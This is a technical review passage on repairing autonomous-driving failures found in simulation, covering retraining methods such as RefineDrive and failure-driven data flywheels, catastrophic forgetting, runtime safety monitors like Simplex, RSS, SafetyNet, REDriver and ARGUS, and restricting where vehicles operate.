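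The second stage, structured correction, gives each failure a diagnosis and a better path. The diagnosis comes from the simulator's records, so it cannot contain a language model's mistaken guess about what happened. For a collision, it gives the time, the object hit and where that object appears in the camera image. For a departure from the drivable area, it gives the time and the side on which the car left.

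When a plan fails, RefineDrive looks for a better path to train on in a bank of human paths from the whole training set. It tests these paths in the failed scene, starting with those whose motion is most similar to the failed plan, and takes the first that avoids an at-fault collision, stays on the drivable area and keeps a safe time to collision. The path the human driver took in the same scene may be a worse choice because it can differ from the failed plan in ways unrelated to the failure. For example, the model might plan to overtake a slow van and clip the kerb, while the human driver stayed behind the van. Training on the human path would discourage overtaking, even though only the steering was wrong.

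The third stage is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on examples of correct answers. The model receives a scene and its own failed plan and learns to produce the diagnosis followed by the corrected path. When the finished model drives, it plans directly from the scene, without first making and repairing a bad plan.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model proposes several paths for the same scene, and training makes the paths that score above the group's average more likely. With the weights the researchers chose, the score is

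R = 2F + (1 − F/2)S + FP/4.

F is 1 if the path passes the same three safety checks and 0 if it fails any of them. S runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when safety margins are larger and when any violation happens later. P also runs from 0 to 1 and measures progress along the route. An unsafe path can score at most 1 and a safe one scores at least 2, so progress can never compensate for a collision. Progress can still outweigh a larger safety margin when both paths are safe. For example, a path with full progress and an S of 0.5 scores 2.5, while a path with no progress and an S of 0.9 scores 2.45.

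Sun, Luo and colleagues tested the result on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real drives, using scenes they had kept out of training. Other traffic follows its recorded movements and doesn't react to the car. Higher scores are better in every column:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Safe time to collision | Progress | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
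| Original model | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Corrections only | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Corrections, then reinforcement learning on the benchmark's overall score | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Corrections using the human driver's path, then reinforcement learning | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
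| Full RefineDrive | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

The overall score rose by four points, mostly because the car stayed on the drivable area more often and made more progress. The collision score hardly changed, although at-fault collisions were one of the two kinds of failure the researchers set out to correct.

The benefit of the corrections is clearer in the safety scores than in the overall score, which was only half a point lower without them. Reinforcement learning alone made the car faster but lowered its collision score from the original model's 98.6 to 97.8. When the corrections came first, the car gained nearly as much progress and its collision score did not fall.

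The diagnoses probably matter less. When the researchers left them out and trained only on the corrected paths, the score before reinforcement learning was 88.3 instead of 88.6. They report one figure per variant without error ranges, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

### Searching and repairing in turns

RefineDrive collects its failures once, from the original model. As training changes the model, some of those failures disappear and new ones can appear. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of ways to train driving models further, notes that most methods still use feedback as a fixed dataset for a single round.

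An earlier method from MIT avoids this by alternating between search and repair. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, treat both as sampling problems. Let θ be the design, meaning everything the engineer can change, and let x be the disturbances, with probability p(x) as before. J(θ, x) is the cost of the resulting run, which is higher when the outcome is worse. The method draws failures and designs with probabilities proportional to these weights:

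- Failures, for a given design: p(x) · exp(J(θ, x))
- Designs, for a given set of n failures: p₀(θ) · exp(−[J(θ, x₁) + … + J(θ, xₙ)]/n)

The first weight balances likelihood against severity. If one disturbance has a cost 1 higher than another's but is only 1/e (about 37%) as probable, the two have the same weight. In the second weight, p₀ describes which designs are feasible or preferred, and a design gets more weight if its average cost over the current failures is low.

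The algorithm starts with random designs and random disturbances. In each round, it samples new designs that withstand the current failures, then samples new failures against the best of those designs. It samples using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a small change and accepts or rejects it, so that over time it visits each possibility in proportion to its weight. In the early rounds, the algorithm can give cost less influence, which spreads the samples out before they concentrate on the worst cases.

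Sampling returns many different failures, whereas an optimiser tends to return one. This matters for retraining because the retrained policy overfits to any cases that are over-represented among the failures (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024, *RADIUM*). For example, training on the collisions from the truck experiment's AST agent would teach a policy mostly about the one pattern that the agent kept repeating.

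Dawson and Fan tested their repaired designs for hidden weaknesses by running each one on 100,000 random disturbances. They compared their sampling method with training on random disturbances and with an optimiser that alternated between attack and repair. For a drone formation and a power grid, both alternatives appeared to have repaired every failure they predicted, but the random tests still turned up many bad outcomes. Only the sampling method correctly predicted how badly its design could perform. However, training on random disturbances sometimes gave better average performance, so preparing for rare failures can make ordinary performance slightly worse.

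MIT News (2023) reported that engineers could pair the approach with any autonomous system. In practice, they need to know p and have a simulator that models the failure. None of the systems in the 2023 paper was a road vehicle.

RADIUM added two driving tasks and policies that work from camera images. It also favours repaired policies that stay close to the original one. In a highway task where the car had to overtake two others, the policy failed in 4.4% of 1,000 random simulations before the repair and 0.6% after it. On a real car at one-tenth scale, failures fell from five in 20 trials to one in 20. This is consistent with the simulation results, but with so few trials the difference could be chance.

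The repaired policy in the highway simulation drove less aggressively and avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. This may well be the right decision, but it means some of the improvement came from not attempting the difficult part of the task.

### Safer or only slower

A collision rate alone cannot show that retraining worked, because a car that never moves also avoids hitting anyone. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They rebuilt real street scenes in simulation and added a stationary vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. The pedestrian came into view 1.1 to 2 seconds before the car would arrive. Each scene had a control, an identical copy without the pedestrian, in which the car should drive on.

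After each round of training, the researchers tested the model again and generated more scenes with the timings it handled worst. If it failed 60% of the time at one timing and 20% at another, they generated three times as many new scenes for the first. The final tests used 200 pairs of scenes, built from locations not used to train the model or to choose between versions of it.

Five rounds raised the collision-free rate of one driving model, ReCogDrive, from 0.390 to 0.765. In a comparison with equal amounts of training, the model reached 0.751 when the researchers updated the failure rates after every round and 0.723 when they kept using the first round's rates. It reached 0.691 when they used the same number of scenes for every timing. Both steps helped, but choosing scenes by failure rate made a slightly larger difference than updating the rates.

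The researchers then repeated the training without the controls. The collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944, so a developer who looked only at collisions would have chosen this version. But in the test scenes without a pedestrian, the car's progress score fell from 0.669 to 0.224, because the car had learned to brake whether or not anyone was there.

Even with the controls, ReCogDrive mainly learned to slow down before it reached the stationary vehicle. Its score for braking once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.045 to 0.185. Careful drivers also slow down beside parked vehicles, so this is a real improvement, but it may not help when nothing beforehand suggests that a pedestrian might step out.

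All these scores are open-loop, meaning that the model proposed paths at fixed points along another driver's route, and its proposals did not affect what happened next. Results can be very different in closed loop, where the model drives and each decision affects its later inputs. Training also improved a second model, AutoVLA, from 0.261 to 0.579 in the open-loop tests. But in closed-loop simulation, the same training raised its pedestrian collision rate from 35.6% to 74.9%. Two more rounds of training, this time in closed loop, lowered the rate to 12.3%.

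Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive in a full-size vehicle on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, and the version with open-loop training in four of five. The version with additional closed-loop training passed safely in two of five, although in simulation it had done so twice as often as the open-loop version. Five trials each are too few to rank the versions, but the results do not support the ranking from simulation.

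### Damage to other skills

A neural network can lose old skills as it learns new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) studies this problem in driving models built on vision-language models, focusing on rare and safety-critical scenes. Too much training alone can cause it. The model in *MindDrive* (2025) did best after two passes of reinforcement learning. With more passes, its success rate dropped from 55.09% to 45.12%, which the paper attributes to forgetting.

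The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes examples from the original training data with the new ones. Luo and colleagues used it and also rejected any version whose error on the original driving task rose by more than 10%. After five rounds, that error was 3.1% higher for ReCogDrive and 13.2% lower for AutoVLA. The researchers then trained both models to stop at stop signs. The models kept most of what they had learned about pedestrians, and ReCogDrive's collision-free rate fell only from 0.765 to 0.733.

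However, the earlier training made the new skill harder to learn. ReCogDrive stopped correctly at the line in 36% of cases, compared with 67% when the researchers trained the original model on stop signs alone. For AutoVLA, the figures were 60% and 90%. If this holds generally, a developer who corrects failures one after another may find each correction harder than the last.

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging results. The researchers retrained two planners on seven groups of recorded human driving, one group at a time, and compared each final version with the original planner. In 24 runs with different training methods and orders, no final version was measurably better in closed-loop simulation. Over the 12 runs with a planner called PlanTF, the updated versions failed 146 times on scenes the original had passed and passed 56 times on scenes it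 had failed. Six of the 12 looked better than the original in an open-loop test, so a company relying on that test would have approved updates that made the driving worse.

Li and colleagues grouped the recordings by type of scene and did not select those that the planners handled badly, so their study doesn't directly test learning from failures. The main comparison also used only 56 test scenes and could have missed a modest improvement. But every final version they retested on a larger set of 630 scenes scored below the original. More driving data doesn't reliably improve a planner that already works, which is a reason to choose the data by what the planner gets wrong. *From Failures to Fixes* (2025) does this with a language model that reads the logs of failed drives and recommends scenarios for retraining.

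Replay made a large difference for the other planner, Diffusion Planner. In one run without replay, it failed 28 of the 48 scenes it had originally passed, compared with only one when replay was used. Such counts are more useful to a developer than an average score, which can stay flat while a policy starts passing some scenes and failing others. *ADReFT* (2025), which presents a tool for correcting decisions while the car is driving, reports both the share of violations the tool fixes and the share of previously successful scenarios it causes to fail.

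Most of the held-out tests in these papers contain new scenes but familiar kinds of failure. RefineDrive used the same definition of failure in training and testing, RADIUM drew its random test cases from the same distribution p, and in Luo and colleagues' scenarios the pedestrians always stepped out from behind a vehicle. Such tests can show that a policy has not merely memorised its training scenes, but they cannot reveal damage to untested skills.

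Li and colleagues looked for that damage by keeping an eighth group of scenes, labelled as high-speed driving, out of every update. Even with replay, which used examples only from the other seven groups, the average distance between Diffusion Planner's path and the human driver's path in the high-speed scenes grew from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of the increase came with the first update, when the researchers also stopped averaging the network's weights over time, so forgetting may not explain all of it.

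## The case for an independent safety check at run time

Retraining can correct only the failures that someone has found. Engineers who favour an independent check assume that a complex learned policy will always have undiscovered ones. They would use the known failures to design a much simpler layer that can override the policy.

Road testing can't show that the undiscovered failures are rare enough. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* puts the fatal accident rate of human drivers in the United States at about one per million hours. A driving policy with the same rate has a 37% chance of completing a million hours of testing without a fatal accident, so completing them without one is weak evidence. The paper proposes a target a thousand times stricter, which would take roughly 30 billion miles to test. Changing one line of planning code could introduce a new failure,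 so the testing would have to start again.

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) describe a related problem with conventional safety mechanisms. Engineers list the hazards in advance and design a way to detect each one, contain its effects and recover. This works in aircraft and factories, but too many things can go wrong on a road. Sifakis and Harel cite a list of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, which can combine into 15,400 pairs. They would keep the old method for hazards that are easy to characterise, such as electromechanical failures. For the rest, they favour specifying a few essential properties and checking them while the vehicle drives.

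An independent run-time check doesn't depend on what caused the failure. A misread sign, a bug in the prediction module and a badly trained planner can all leave the car too close to the vehicle ahead, and a monitor that measures the gap can respond to all three. But someone has to decide which properties are essential. Sifakis and Harel also admit that the monitor must detect a violation early enough for the vehicle to avoid the harm, which takes a good understanding of how the vehicle moves.

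### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that operators could upgrade control software without having to trust the new version. It has three parts:

- The untrusted controller does most of the driving. It performs well but is too complex to verify. In an autonomous vehicle, it may be a neural network.
- The trusted controller is simple enough to verify but drives less well. It may only be able to brake in lane.
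- The switching rule determines which controller is in charge. A runtime monitor applies it continuously.

Course slides based on *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, by Sha of the University of Illinois, present an independent check as part of a general pattern for combining performance with robustness. For example, a fast sorting program may contain bugs, but a few lines of code can check whether its output is in order and contains the right items. If the check fails, a slower program that has been proved correct sorts the original list, so the final result is right whatever bugs the fast program has.

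A car cannot go back and try again, so the switch to the trusted controller has to happen while that controller can still prevent the crash. If the trusted controller can only brake, at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the switch must happen at least 27 metres before a stationary obstacle. Any delay in the brakes increases this distance. A trusted controller that could also steer around the obstacle would allow a later switch, but it would be harder to verify.

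*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a safety mechanism with several trusted controllers, each able to recover from a different set of states. Engineers analyse the controllers beforehand, and a monitor uses the results to work out which of them could take over in the current conditions. Simulations supported the design, but physical tests exposed dynamics that the model had left out. The researchers had to adjust one parameter, how far ahead the monitor predicts, to give it a safety margin.

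Sifakis and Harel distinguish their architecture from Simplex, which they describe as sending the system to a fail-safe state after the switch and shutting it down. Their monitor instead returns control to the untrusted system once that system has recovered. Newer versions of Simplex also switch in both directions, so the distinction has largely disappeared.

An independent check appeals to a company that retrains its driving policy every few weeks mainly because the safety argument should rest on the check, not the policy. In principle, the company could then replace the policy without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a natural and widely used way of certifying such checks does not keep the argument independent of the policy. A failure search still matters in this design, but its results go to a different team.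 *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes testing as the source of the failure modes and thresholds that a Simplex-style layer uses.

### Setting a following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that could supply such thresholds. The driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident, and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It can still be in a crash, for example if it is boxed in on all sides and a neighbouring car swerves into it.

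The rule for following another car asks how large the gap must be if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. It assumes that the following car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the following car, w is the speed of the car ahead, ρ is the response time and a is the following car's maximum acceleration during that time. The following car then brakes at b or harder, and the car ahead brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it brakes, the third term is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

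Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The required gap depends heavily on the response time:

| Distance in metres | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1.0 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered before braking | 10.25 | 21.0 |
| Covered while braking | 55.1 | 60.5 |
| Covered by the car ahead | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| Required gap | 40.4 | 56.5 |

Suppose a developer builds a monitor that assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds. A search in simulation then finds rear-end collisions in which the car started braking one second after the car ahead did. The monitor had accepted gaps of 40.4 metres, but the rule requires 56.5 metres with the true response time. In the worst case the rule allows for, the car would hit the stopped vehicle at about 11 metres per second. The developer can correct this by changing the response time, ρ, from 0.5 to 1.0 seconds, without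 retraining the policy or knowing why it followed so closely.

Instead of using the larger gap, the developer could find and remove the cause of the delay, or have the car slow down when traffic is dense. With a response time of one second, a gap of 40.4 metres is enough if both cars travel at 15.7 metres per second. RSS can be used to calculate how large a change each option requires, but not to decide which option is best.

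The guarantee also holds only within the assumed limits. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the last term disappears, and the required gap with a response time of 0.5 seconds rises from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. Gaps based on the worst case would be hard to keep in city traffic. Mobileye wanted to avoid such overdefensive driving, which it expected to confuse other drivers and block traffic.

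### Checking a learned planner on city streets

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early road test of a layered design by Toyota's Woven Planet. The team trained a neural network to plan by imitating 300 hours of human driving and put a rule-based fallback layer after it. The layer checks that the car can physically follow each planned path, that the path obeys traffic rules such as stopping at red lights, and that it does not come too close to where other road users are likely to be. If a path fails any check, the layer generates simple alternatives, such as keeping speed, keeping distance or making an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and picks the one closest to the network's plan.

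The researchers replayed recorded city scenes that they had kept out of training. Other road users stayed on their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid the car.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With fallback layer | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

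Driving counted as passive when the car fell behind the recorded human driver and drove more than 5 metres per second slower. The layer prevented about 87 collisions per 1,000 miles but added about 63 episodes of passive driving. The drop in uncomfortable braking is more surprising, because one might expect a safety layer to brake harder.

The network alone collided about once every 11 miles, so the layer had many obvious mistakes to catch. With the layer, the car collided about once every 217 miles, which is far too often for a vehicle without a safety driver, even though the test counted passing within 5 centimetres of something as a collision. This 95% reduction doesn't show that the layer would prevent 95% of a good planner's collisions, which are probably harder to catch.

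The interventions also helped Vitelli and colleagues find faults in the network. Reviewing the cases by hand, they found that the network cut corners too closely and seemed to treat large vehicles as ordinary cars. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic at junctions, which they traced to artificial disturbances they had added to the training data. A company with such a safety layer can use the record of its interventions to decide what to retrain.

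Some failures got past the checks. In one simulated scene, the network had already brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The fallback path then passed uncomfortably close to that vehicle. The safety layer did not limit how near the car could drive to the edge of its lane, and it allowed too little for errors in predicting other vehicles. A new rule or a larger margin could close either gap.

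The researchers then drove more than 150 miles on public roads in San Francisco, with safety drivers. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. That made it a regular part of the driving rather than an emergency system, so it had to drive well.

### Repairing a plan before the car follows it

SafetyNet replaces a bad plan with a simple one, whereas *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) makes a small change to the original plan. It sits between Apollo's planning and control modules and checks each plan against Chinese traffic laws expressed in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on values that change over time, such as "the speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds".

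Like FixDrive, REDriver uses robustness, a measure of how far a plan is from a violation. If a plan's robustness falls below a chosen threshold, REDriver finds the earliest point where this happens. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how strongly each quantity affects robustness at that point, and changes whichever quantity under the car's control has the most effect.

In one worked example, a car is approaching a traffic light that is about to turn red. The formalised law applies within 2 metres of the stop line, and the plan puts the car 8.15 metres from the line after six seconds. The robustness is therefore 6.15, below the example's threshold of 10. The gradient for the distance to the line is 0.5, so REDriver moves the planned position back by (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 metres. The control module then slows the car earlier, and the rest of the plan does not change.

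The researchers tested REDriver at three junctions where an earlier search in simulation had made Apollo break the traffic-light law. They ran each scene 100 times:

| Junction | Runs passed by Apollo | With REDriver, threshold 0.6 | With REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 98 | 80 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 91 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

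At the first junction, the best thresholds raised the result to 99. Apollo had often failed at the first two junctions because it stopped at a green light when it had room to go. REDriver made it drive on, and the average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 seconds to about 45. A safety check can therefore correct excessive caution, as long as someone has written a rule against it. At the T-junction, traffic was heavy and Apollo often issued a stop command. This command overrides any planned path, so REDriver's repairs had no effect in those cases.

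The threshold determines how cautious the check is. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the share of plans that REDriver changed from 3–8% to 17–52%, because many legal plans have a robustness of about 1. The unnecessary changes made the driving worse, and at the T-junction the car passed fewer runs than it did with Apollo alone. Raising the threshold slightly too far in response to a simulated failure may therefore cause more failures than it prevents.

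These results show that REDriver can fix failures already found in simulation. Sun and colleagues replayed scenes known to cause violations, so they did not test whether the same settings would prevent other violations. They also assume that the sensor data are accurate. They could not test some laws. For example, REDriver could order the fog lights on, but the simulated car had no working ones.

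### Taking control and giving it back

REDriver requires a driving system with separate planning and control modules. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns camera images into a planned path. Argus has three parts: a monitor that looks for hazards, a mitigator that can drive the car, and a gate that selects which plan goes to the controls.

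The monitor predicts the movements of the car and other road users over the next three seconds. It enlarges their outlines as it predicts further ahead, to allow for errors. It then checks for overlaps, and reports a collision hazard only if the predicted collision has not moved further away since the previous check. It also checks for missed stop signals and for a car that has stopped where it shouldn't.

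In the setting that worked best, the gate hands control to the mitigator when four of the last five checks report a collision or stop-signal hazard. The mitigator plans a route around fixed obstacles and sets the speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from the crosswalk tests. It applies the formula to every road user that might be in the way and uses the lowest resulting speed. The original system gets control back after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard.

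The researchers added Argus to three end-to-end systems in the CARLA driving simulator. On 220 short routes with hazards, the share of routes completed without a violation rose from 14.6% to 32.7% for TCP, from 14.1% to 39.6% for UniAD and from 17.3% to 39.1% for VAD. On 20 longer and harder routes, that share stayed at zero for all three. Argus also raised Apollo's success rate on the short routes from 12.7% to 36.8%, compared with 30.5% for REDriver.

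Wang and colleagues report that Argus prevented 64.38% of violations. This is an average over collisions, missed stop signals and stalls on both sets of routes, and stalls fell the most. On the short routes, collisions fell by only 51%. With Argus, UniAD's collisions fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre. The benchmark has many hazards, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving, but they show that many collisions can still happen with a check when the underlying policy is weak.

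The researchers counted a takeover as necessary if it came in the three seconds before a violation. Argus took over before about 94% of violations (a recall of 0.942). Its precision was 0.639, so more than a third of its takeovers were unnecessary. On a smaller set of ten routes, acting on a single alarm caught every violation but lowered precision to 0.3. Waiting for eight alarms in ten checks raised precision to 0.6 but missed half the violations. Needless takeovers have drawbacks, but in this test waiting for more alarms was clearly worse.

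Wang and colleagues' formal safety guarantee assumes accurate perception and an accurate model of the vehicle. A car that uses their car-following formula can crash when its perception is noisy, as Warner and colleagues found in the truck experiment. The mitigator's settings also include a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road.

Speed is another concern. With camera images, the monitor took an average of 0.37 seconds per check on the test computer, mostly to build a map of the surroundings. Four checks in a row would take about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 30 metres. The researchers point out that the monitor is still faster than the systems it checks. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but an engineer using Argus on a road would still have to include it in the response time, as in the RSS example.

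### Commands that are safe but wrong

A car can fail without being close to a collision, for example by entering a closed lane. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, add such failures to the check. Their monitor tracks the vehicle's physical state x and its mission state z, which includes the checkpoints it has passed and how much of its fuel budget is left. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the monitor predicts both states for the next H steps. It accepts the command only if every predicted state satisfies two sets of conditions:

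- Platform safety: enough distance to other vehicles, enough time to collision and enough margin to the edge of the road.
- Mission feasibility: the vehicle can still reach its remaining checkpoints and its goal within the budget, without entering a restricted area.

If the command fails, a fallback controller keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

The test used a simple highway simulator and faults that the researchers inserted into the commands, rather than failures found by a search. Over 108 runs, the vehicle completed its mission 44% of the time without a check and 73% with the new monitor. Entries into restricted areas fell from 31% of runs to 15%. A Simplex design that checked only platform safety detected none of the mission faults, and its success rate was also 44%.

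Simplex's monitor had no rules about checkpoints or restricted areas, so that result isn't evidence against Simplex. A monitor enforces only the requirements it contains. Similarly, a search in simulation finds only the kinds of failure it is set up to count. If the search counted only collisions, it would never report that the car drives into closed lanes, and the engineers would have no reason to add a rule against it.

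When the monitor checked only one step ahead, the success rate was 52%, with almost 17 fallbacks per run, because it detected problems too late to correct them. With four steps, success rose to 72% and fallbacks fell to about five per run, and checking further ahead barely helped. In runs without inserted faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands.

The remaining failures suggest a weakness in the fallback controller. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback activated but was not enough. The vehicle also had a platform-safety failure in 24 runs, and 21 involved dense traffic. The monitor detected the mission fault late or missed it in only nine runs, so a more sensitive monitor would have made little difference in most of the 30. The vehicles needed a fallback that could do more than stay in lane and slow down, but such a controller would be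 harder to verify.

Simulated tests can also make the fallback look better than it would be on a road. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) adds a Simplex-style monitor that switches from a vision-language-action model to a fallback when the planned path conflicts with the navigation command. The fallback is CARLA's built-in rule-based driver, which has access to a detailed map and the exact positions of all road users, information that no real car's fallback has.

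### When the monitor cannot trust its sensors

A check that uses the same perception as the driving policy can make the same mistakes. SafetyNet relies on the vehicle's main perception and prediction modules, and REDriver relies on Apollo's.

Many Simplex designs therefore keep the outputs of neural networks away from the monitor. This keeps the monitor independent but makes its detection simpler and less capable. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck and derives conditions under which a monitor can use learned outputs without losing its safety guarantee. A hypothetical monitor might use a neural network only to add obstacles to its map, never to remove them. It might brake for something that isn't there, but the network could not make it ignore a pedestrian that its own sensors had detected.

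Another approach is to plan for the loss of perception before it happens. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, do this with model predictive control (MPC), a method that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, and then plans again. They tested their approach in simulation on a drone and a taxiing aircraft, not on cars.

Their method depends on a recovery set, which is a set of safe states in which the vehicle can remain indefinitely by following a simple policy that doesn't need the unreliable sensors. For a drone, the set may contain all the states in which the drone has landed away from a road. For the taxiing aircraft, the researchers used states in which it has stopped on the runway.

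At every step, the controller makes two plans. The normal plan leads toward the goal, and the fallback plan leads to the recovery set using only reliable measurements, such as speed. The fallback plan must work for every disturbance and perception error within set limits. Both plans begin with the same action. If the monitor raises an alarm after that action, the vehicle can follow the rest of the fallback plan, which the controller worked out while perception was still reliable.

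Planning a fallback in advance changes how the vehicle behaves even when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down on the near side and crossed only once it had a plan for landing safely on the far side. With a second controller, which worked out a fallback only after the drone's vision failed, the drone had to crash-land on the road.

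### Calibrating the alarm

The guarantee for the fallback plan holds only if the alarm comes no later than the first perception error that exceeds the limit. For the aircraft, the limit was an error of 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in distance from the centre line. The vehicle doesn't know its true position, so it can't measure these errors directly. Instead, it uses an anomaly score, which measures how unusual a camera image looks compared with the training images. The score that triggers the alarm still has to be chosen.

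Sinha and colleagues answer it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past examples. They run the vehicle in simulation, where the true errors are known, and record the anomaly score at the first excessive error in each run. The threshold then depends on how a new score ranks among the recorded ones. Suppose there are 49 recorded faults with different scores, and the developer sets the risk parameter δ to 0.08. The alarm sounds whenever the current score is above the fourth-lowest recorded score. The chance of missing a new fault is then at most

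δ + 1/(49 + 1) = 0.08 + 0.02 = 10%.

The method achieves the guaranteed rate of missed faults however poor the anomaly score is, but a poor score requires a threshold so low that the alarm also sounds in many harmless situations.

In the aircraft test, the researchers trained the vision network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings and then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the alarm on 100 simulated runs and tested it on 900 more. The rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting they tried. When they set the total risk to 10%, no aircraft left the runway. The alarm almost never sounded in runs without an excessive perception error, even when they lowered the risk to 5%.

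The fallback still sometimes stopped the aircraft needlessly. The researchers calculated that without it, slightly over 80% of the stopped aircraft would have failed and the rest would have stayed safe. Some perception errors exceed the limit without putting the aircraft in danger, for example because the weather clears or the aircraft has plenty of room. The anomaly score measures how strange the image looks, which is only loosely related to whether the aircraft will leave the runway. Raising the error limit would avoid some of these stops, but the controller would then have to allow for larger errors all the time and drive more cautiously. The method also cannot resume normal operation after an alarm.

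Calibrating the monitor requires many simulated failures. To guarantee a miss rate of 5%, a developer needs at least 20 recorded faults, and to guarantee 0.1%, at least 1,000. These faults must also come from runs that resemble those in service. The collisions that the AST agent caused in the truck experiment would not qualify, because the agent chose the errors to cause a crash. A developer could use such collisions to learn what the monitor should look for, but would need ordinary random runs to set the threshold.

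The same condition limits how freely a company can update its driving policy. A new policy may follow other cars more closely or take corners differently, so the vehicle encounters different situations from those in the calibration runs. The bound on missed faults then includes an extra term for this difference, and Sinha and colleagues say that this term cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions. The company can keep the same monitor but would have to repeat the calibration runs after each update to keep the original guarantee.

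## The case for limiting where the vehicle drives and stopping it safely

Retraining a policy or building a monitor takes time, and the known failure can happen again if the vehicles keep driving in the meantime. Some engineers therefore argue that a developer without a proven fix should first keep its vehicles out of the conditions that cause the failure.

Limiting where a vehicle drives requires no new driving skill, so a company can do it the same day it finds a failure. It also takes less diagnosis than a repair. If cars keep hitting simulated pedestrians on one badly lit street, keeping them off that street prevents those collisions and any undiscovered failures that happen only there.

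### Finding the boundary

A simulated crash is one point in a dangerous region, but a limit has to follow the region's edge. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) describes a way to find such an edge for perception. Let η stand for the performance of the perception system, for example the distance at which it detects an obstacle. A simulator estimates the probability of failure for each value of η, and the acceptable values form the set

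I = {η : P_fail(η) < γ},

where γ is the failure probability that the engineers will tolerate. To turn this into a limit on driving, they also have to measure how η changes with the weather.

Suppose a car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road. At 40 miles per hour, it needs about 49 metres to stop. If it detects standing water from 80 metres away in light rain but only 30 metres away in heavy rain, it should not drive at 40 miles per hour in heavy rain. The developer can exclude faster roads in such weather or cap the car's speed at about 30 miles per hour, so that it can stop within 30 metres.

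Real detection distances vary from one moment to the next, so the engineers have to estimate the probability of a crash for each combination of conditions. Showing that this probability is below one in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 random runs without a crash, so testing every combination of ten rain levels and ten speeds would take about 300,000 runs. The simulated rain also has to affect the sensors as real rain does. Waymo (2022) describes using weather data from its vehicles' sensors to improve its weather simulations, and says its weather research informs its ODDs.

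### Enforcing the limit

The simplest limit is a map exclusion, where the route planner treats a road as closed, permanently or at certain times. This works even if the car's perception is poor, as long as the car knows where it is. A softer version adds a penalty to the road, say ten minutes of travel time, so the car uses it only when every other route would take more than ten minutes longer.

Weather controls usually depend on information from outside the car. An operations team watches forecasts and live conditions, then closes an area, reduces the fleet or pauses the service. Waymo told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that National Weather Service alerts are one of several inputs to its monitoring. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), each vehicle also measures the conditions around it and shares the data with the other vehicles in its city. A car that detects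 poor grip lowers its own speed.

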